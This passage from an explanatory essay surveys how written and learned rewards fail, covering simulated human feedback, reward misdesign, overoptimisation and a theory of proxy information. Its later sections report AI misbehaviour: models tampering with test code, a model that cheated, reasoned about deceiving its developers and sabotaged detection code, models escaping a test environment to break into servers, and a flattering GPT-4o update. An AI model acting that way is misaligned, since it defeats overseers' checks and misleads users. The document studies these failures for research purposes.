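When Sparrow chose among several candidate replies after training, the developers used the geometric mean instead, which for the same scores is

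$$0.001^{1/23} \approx 0.741$$

The violation lowers the rule score by about 4% in the first case and 26% in the second, although the human judgements are identical in both.

### Human feedback without people

In many RLHF experiments, researchers take a task with a hand-written reward, hide the reward from the agent, and use it to generate the labels that a person might otherwise have given. Christiano and colleagues generated synthetic choices between clips this way, and Kharyal and colleagues used simulated ratings alongside a study with real participants.

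Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, simulated a different kind of label. Their agents learn a range of behaviours, such as running and backflips, without being given a single task. A person is supposed to watch short clips and either name the behaviour or mark the clip as irrelevant. In most of the experiments, a program does this instead. For a clip $\sigma$ of $H$ steps, it calculates

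$$p(c \mid \sigma) = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{t} r^c_t}{H\,\tau^c},\ 1\right)$$

where $r^c_t$ is a hand-written reward for behaviour $c$ at step $t$ and $\tau^c$ is a threshold. The program finds the behaviour with the highest $p$ and applies that label with probability $p$. Otherwise it marks the clip as irrelevant.

In one task, an agent moves around a circular room and earns a reward of 1 for each step inside a target region. Suppose a clip has 25 steps, 10 of them inside the region, and the threshold is 0.5. The clip gets the region's label with probability $10/(25 \times 0.5)$, or 80%. A clip that never enters the region always gets the label "irrelevant", even if it ends just outside.

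Researchers simulate people mainly to save labelling time and make experiments repeatable. The method used 1,400 labels per training run. When the researchers labelled clips themselves, 400 took about 20 minutes, so 1,400 would take about 70. Five runs on each of four simulated robots would need more than 23 hours of labelling, not counting tests of any variations. A program also lets researchers control the errors in the labels. Hussonnois and colleagues simulated judges who made mistakes or gave too much weight to one end of a clip, and found that performance before fine-tuning fell significantly when more than half the labels were wrong.

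Experiments like these can show whether an algorithm recovers a known goal from a certain number and type of labels. They can't show that people would give those labels and, because a designer wrote the goal, they can't show that feedback conveys anything a designer could not write.

Hussonnois and colleagues provided 400 labels themselves for clips from the circular room with four target regions, and these disagreed with the simulated labels 30% of the time. They attribute this partly to randomness in both sets of labels, but mainly to a mismatch between the formula and human judgement. People often accepted paths that ended just outside a region, which the program rejected.

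That explanation is plausible, but the 30% alone can't establish it. A simulated judge that applies a label with probability 80% would disagree with itself 32% of the time if it labelled the same clip twice, since $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. The human labellers also knew the task well, and moving around a room is much simpler than most things people want from a robot. The agents still learned similar behaviours from both sets of labels, so the designers' formula was good enough for this task, even if people would have drawn the boundaries differently.

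### Delegated specification or human judgement

Human feedback can be seen as a specification that designers delegate. They write instructions, then hire people who agree with them to apply those instructions to thousands of examples. This describes some projects well. When Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer the clip in which a robot moved further to the right, the contractors judged by eye what a short program could have measured exactly. Detailed scoring guidelines bring other projects closer to this description, since they are meant to reduce differences between annotators.

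The other interpretation is that people supply judgement that the instructions don't contain. OpenAI's instructions don't determine whether one answer about grief is "much more helpful" than another, so somebody has to read both and decide. The near misses in the circular room are a simpler example, because people treated the edge of a region as approximate without needing a rule about it.

The rate at which labellers agree doesn't show how much of the goal their instructions determine. Suppose the instructions determine one right answer for every comparison, and each labeller independently finds it with probability $q$. Two labellers then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate would follow if $q$ were about 0.84. But labellers who made no mistakes and had different values could also agree 73% of the time.

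*AIR* (2025) varied the annotation method, the prompts and the pairs of answers separately, and measured how each affected the trained models. Asking annotators to score one answer at a time worked better than using pairwise comparisons or detailed guidelines. This is good evidence that the way developers ask for judgements affects the trained model, but the annotators were language models, so the study provides little evidence about what different people would contribute.

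Buyl and colleagues found that human priorities may not reach the final model. Their reward models ranked principles fairly similarly to the human labels, but when they used them to train two language models, neither model's ranking moved closer to the human one. On the Anthropic data, one model ordered 69% of pairs of principles differently from people before training and 71% afterwards. However, they measured this by having the models choose between answers, and those choices may differ from what the models write.

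A better test would vary instructions and labellers independently. Researchers could write several sets of instructions, recruit several groups of people, and have every group use every set on the same prompts and answers. They would then train a model on each combination, keeping everything else the same. For some measured behaviour $y$, such as how often the model refuses a risky request, the results could be described by

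$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + (ab)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ the effect of instructions $i$, $b_j$ the effect of group $j$, and $(ab)_{ij}$ the effect of combining those instructions with that group. The last term is random variation, which the researchers could estimate by repeating each training run. If models for the two groups refused 20% and 24% of requests under one set of instructions and 60% and 64% under another, the instructions would account for most of the difference. If the groups differed only under vague instructions, that would show that people's own judgement affects the results when the instructions leave room for it.

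Even then, a small difference between groups would not prove that people had contributed nothing, because they might all share a judgement that is missing from the instructions, such as accepting a near miss. The experiment would also need labels from people who were told only to choose which is better, and labels from a program that applied only the written criteria. A program could apply "further to the right" but not "much more helpful", and using a language model instead would add the model's own judgement. Outsiders can't run even the simpler version for commercial chatbots. As Lambert points out, companies rarely release their labelling instructions, so outsiders can't check how closely the trained model follows them.

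## How written and learned goals go wrong

A designer's formula, a person's judgement and a reward model's prediction can each give an agent the wrong goal, and the resulting behaviour can look the same. When the coffee robot spills half the cup, its formula may have no term for spilling, or its judges may not have seen the spill. The judges may also have been right about every clip, but the reward model learned to reward smooth movement because it went with full cups in those clips. On a steep ramp, the robot can move smoothly and still spill.

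Each mistake needs a different repair. An engineer can find out which one happened by checking how the reward scores a good trip and a bad one, and then showing both trips to people again.

| Mistake | What the engineer finds | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong formula | The written reward scores the bad trip at least as high as the good one | Change the formula, or measure something new |
| Wrong judgement | People who see the bad trip the same way approve of it again | Give them a better view, more time or a different question |
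| Wrong generalisation | People dislike the bad trip, but the reward model scores it highly | Collect judgements of the new behaviour, improve the reward model, or train less hard against it |

If the reward already scores the good trip higher, the goal may be fine and the robot may need more training. More comparisons of the same kind help only with the third mistake. They make the second worse by increasing the reward model's confidence in wrong scores.

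### Formulas that reward the wrong behaviour

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, although most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

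The researchers took the score from the game and assumed that it would reflect the goal of finishing. DeepMind (2020) describes the same points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. On that description, one fix would be to convert the points into a potential, so that a full circle earns nothing. But the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, so the conversion could leave the agent with little to aim for unless someone first added a reward for finishing.

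Flawed reward functions also appear in published research. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. In 13 of them, the reward clearly included shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. For nine of the ten papers they studied closely, they could calculate the reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car a higher reward.

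To test the remaining two, they asked how much risk each reward accepts. A reward is indifferent between parking and driving when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the total reward for each outcome and $p$ is the chance of arriving safely. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a completed trip, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Then $p$ is 0.5, so the reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than half its trips. To demand 999 safe trips for every crash, the designer would have to set the crash penalty at −9,990.

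By this measure, none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for such drivers. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

A designer might defend the small penalties by arguing that an untrained agent facing a huge crash penalty will learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept the problem but suggest other solutions, such as starting from a competent policy or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training. Either way, the designer writes down the true reward separately from whatever helps the agent learn. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping did this.

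Using language models to write rewards hasn't removed the problem. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched clips of the resulting behaviour. Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl in a simulated human body, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. A better search for rewards would not have helped here, because the benchmark score used to judge the results was itself a flawed formula.

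### How experts tune a reward

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues wrote the reward function as a weighted sum, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or terms until the agent behaved well. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning do this for an hour each. Most were PhD students, and the ten with the best agents earned a bonus.

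The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

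Sixteen of the 30 designers (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% in opposite corners. A reward can therefore be right on the map its designer had in mind and wrong on another, which is the assumption behind inverse reward design.

One participant chose these rewards per step:

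| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The participant had ranked the four states by how good they seemed. But an agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 at every step without risking the −1, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. Of the 30 experts, 83% described choosing numbers by how good each state is, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up. The trainer who praised the coffee robot for each step forward also overlooked how rewards add up.

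Tuning also led some participants to abandon rewards that worked better with some algorithms than the ones they kept. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easier layout. They retrained agents on every reward these people had tried, using three standard algorithms. In 15 cases (68%), an abandoned reward did much better than the final choice with at least one algorithm. With one algorithm, a reward that one participant abandoned scored 138,092, while its replacement scored 1,031.

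In a larger computational test, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until the agent does well may therefore be fitting it to the algorithm. The study used one small task, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. Still, 97% of participants shaped the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

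Knox and colleagues would allow tuning when the designer is adjusting a separate shaping reward, or when watching the agent has changed the designer's idea of the task. Designers can also check a formula against people's preferences before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well the two agree about which behaviour is better. This can reveal errors in the formula, but it relies on the preferences being accurate and can't detect errors in them.

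### Judgements that are wrong

In OpenAI's early work on learning from comparisons, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators approved based on what they saw, and additional evaluators would have approved too. A second camera angle or a depth cue would have helped.

Some qualities don't show on video from any angle. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one policy for a robot that scratches a patient's arm scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. People's ratings of whether a task had succeeded correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 for tasks with patients. Replacing the formula with human judgements of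 the same clips would have left the force unmeasured. A force sensor would fix this, and its reading could be added to the formula or shown to the judges.

Human judgements can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

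For example, suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs give them 0.2 and 0.8. If the thumbs count half as much as the main reward, the candid answer wins by 1.1 to 1.0. If they count equally, the flattering answer wins by 1.4 to 1.2, even though the users' judgements are the same.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed whether they liked an answer, but OpenAI wanted to know whether it was good for them. The error was partly in the users' judgements and partly in the formula, because the developers chose to use the ratings and decided how much they should count. More ratings would not have fixed either problem. OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the model. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model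 based on the trial users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check on the ratings because they had much the same bias.

### Right judgements, wrong generalisation

When people judge a model's answers, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from a wrong judgement or from a reward model that learned the wrong thing from a correct one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separated the two by replacing the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which scored pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy. Because the gold model's scores defined what was good, every label was correct, and any failure had to come from what the proxy learned from the labels.

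As optimisation went on, the proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. For a method that generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the distance from the original model, the same distance that the penalty in RLHF measures. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is 1.25 and comes from choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, would lower the score to about 1.16. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$, and the shape is similar.

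Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise were normally distributed with the same spread. On average, the gold score would then rise by half as much as the proxy's score, but it wouldn't fall. The fall suggests that optimisation finds particular kinds of answer that the proxy scores too highly.

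The experiments also tested several fixes. Larger proxies and more labels both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Penalising distance from the original model worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Dropping the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that nearly the same formula fits methods that train directly on comparisons, and that correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across methods and model sizes.

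Collecting more comparisons turns out to be a slow repair. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the improvement over the original policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in the true quality of answers, $K$ is how far the policy may move, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 0.1 and $K$ is large, 10,000 comparisons allow an improvement of up to 3.9 times $\sigma$, and a million allow up to 4.9. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by 27%. The proof makes the unrealistic assumption that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, but curves of this form fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model very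 well.

A more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), language models judged pairs of stories, and their verdicts were used to train another model to write. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, labeled the smaller judges' training data and rated the resulting stories. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the larger judge more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once, but the judges that answered at once produced the higher-rated writer in seven of eight matched settings.

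With one reasoning judge, the writer's rating reached 803 and then fell to 501. An untrained version of the same judge had brought its writer to 542 by that point, although it agreed with the reference on 60% of pairs, compared with 83% for the trained one. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause, and a follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive. Even so, developers should test a reward model on what the current policy writes, since a good result on old examples doesn't guarantee a good one on new ones.

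### Tests as targets

A model can pass an automated check without doing the task, even though a program can't misjudge an answer in the way a person might. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models sometimes edited the code that scored them or copied a stored reference answer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) measures this behaviour using programming tasks whose tests have been changed to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into servers of the company Hugging Face to get the solution to a benchmark problem.

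These cases show how models behave when tested. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, examined what happens when training rewards such behaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick made the program exit with a success code before any test could fail.

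In one study, a model learned to cheat on its training tasks and, at about the same time, began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It reasoned about deceiving its developers and cooperated with malicious users. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. The researchers had chosen tasks that were vulnerable to cheating and supplied the tricks, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

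Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. RLHF on chat-style conversations worked only partly, because the model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model went on cheating. The reward was the same with and without this instruction, so what a model learns from a reward depends partly on whether the rewarded behaviour seems acceptable.

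Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with comparisons of clips, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. His reasons are that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The studies above support his claim about gaming, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a takeover is or when it might happen.

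### Which errors training can tolerate

In September 2026, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues published *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough: LLM Post-training is Robust to Erroneous Rewards*, whose subtitle seems surprising against this background. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions with expert rubrics. Twelve language models served as judges during training, and three stronger models then graded the results.

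The cheap judges did well. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for the most expensive of the three graders, and achieved 95% of the improvement available from the best judge in each setting. A judge's agreement with the graders did not always predict how good a model it would train. On the medical questions, Grok 4.20 produced a model that scored 0.46, while a judge that agreed more with the graders produced one that scored 0.37.

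Robustness had limits even here. With the weakest judge, the smallest model ended well below where it had started. An 8-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers also got worse, even though it agreed reasonably well with the graders.

The errors in this study were natural mistakes by real judges. Earlier work by some of the same researchers used artificial errors on programming tests, and found that randomly reversing up to 20% of the results lowered performance by only about one point. Random errors do so little harm because they weaken the training signal but still leave right answers with the higher average reward. If the check gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 20% of results are reversed at random, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2.

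An error with a pattern is different because a model can learn to exploit it. Suppose a judge passes every answer that ends by advising the user to see a doctor, and 5% of wrong answers end that way before training. The judge then looks accurate on a fixed test. But a model that discovers the pattern can end every answer that way, and the judge will then pass all of its answers, including the wrong ones.

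Plesner and colleagues state that they ran no dedicated test for biases that a model could exploit. They measured the judges' agreement on fixed answers, and training was fairly short. The graders were also language models, which may share biases with the judges. The results are good evidence that developers don't need the most accurate judge in this kind of training. The results don't conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding or Anthropic's, which concern errors that models learn to exploit during optimisation.

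### Comparing the two on equal terms

Written and learned rewards both fail, but none of these studies shows which fails sooner on the same task, given the same human effort and the same amount of optimisation.

Christiano and colleagues came close to a fair comparison of written and learned rewards by testing human comparisons against the built-in score. But they also measured success by that score, so on the standard tasks the written reward could not be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* holds tasks and training budgets equal, but it compares only methods for writing reward code. Raychev and colleagues match the writers and the length of training, but all their rewards come from learned judges.

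Equal optimisation is hard even to define. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by distance from the original model, and found that reinforcement learning moves much further than choosing the best of $n$ answers for the same improvement. They conclude that distance shouldn't be used to compare methods. An alternative would be to train against each reward until an independent measure of success starts to fall, and then compare the highest scores reached on that measure. Neither the designer nor the judges could have used the measure already. It could be, for example, the amount of coffee left in the cup.

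Researchers can match human effort more easily, by giving designers and judges the same number of hours. In OpenAI's backflip experiment, human comparisons worked better than a hand-programmed reward, but this is a single case, and nobody optimized either reward until it failed.

### One theory for both

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, from March 2026, treats written and learned rewards the same way instead of comparing them. A designer has a true reward $r^*$ over outcomes and gives the agent a proxy $\hat{r}$, which may be written or learned. The analysis depends only on how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward.

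The central theorem says that if a fully capable agent maximises the proxy and the result is still acceptable, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}} \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(V^{\dagger} \,\|\, \varepsilon\right)$$

bits. $V^{\dagger}$ is the lowest acceptable value, and $\varepsilon$ is roughly the value that results from maximising an arbitrary reward. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different the two are, treated as the probabilities of heads for two coins. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that it could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. If this chance is small, the designer has to say something about a great many outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unavailable.

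With $V^{\dagger} = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the second factor is about 4 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two clips supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 4 million comparisons, or 4 billion if $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a billion. Hand-written code isn't limited to one bit per judgement, but the person writing it still has to know what to write.

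The result rests on strong assumptions:

- The reward depends only on the outcome, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about the environment.
- The agent knows the environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy exactly.
- Acting at random is fairly harmless, while maximising an arbitrary reward is disastrous.
- What the designer values has no connection with what the agent is able to bring about.
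- The value of one outcome says nothing about the value of another.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because reward models are useful only if judgements of some outcomes can be generalised to others. A second theorem relaxes it by grouping outcomes that have the same value. The paper argues that the number of bits would remain huge, since outcomes in the same group are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. This is plausible for some groups but not all. For example, a full cup can reach the desk by many routes, and if one is blocked another may be open. If the designer's values follow broad groups like this, far fewer bits would be enough.

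A third theorem shows, by contrast, that even a proxy with very little information can improve on acting at random if something limits how hard the agent optimises it. This matches Gao and colleagues' curves, which rise before they fall, although the theorem doesn't establish where the limit should be.

The theory covers human feedback only when people give all of it in advance. If people watch the agent and correct the reward as it learns, the first assumption no longer holds, and the paper suggests such correction as one way to avoid the problem. It is unclear how well this would work with a very capable agent, because people would have to notice what was wrong before the agent caused harm.
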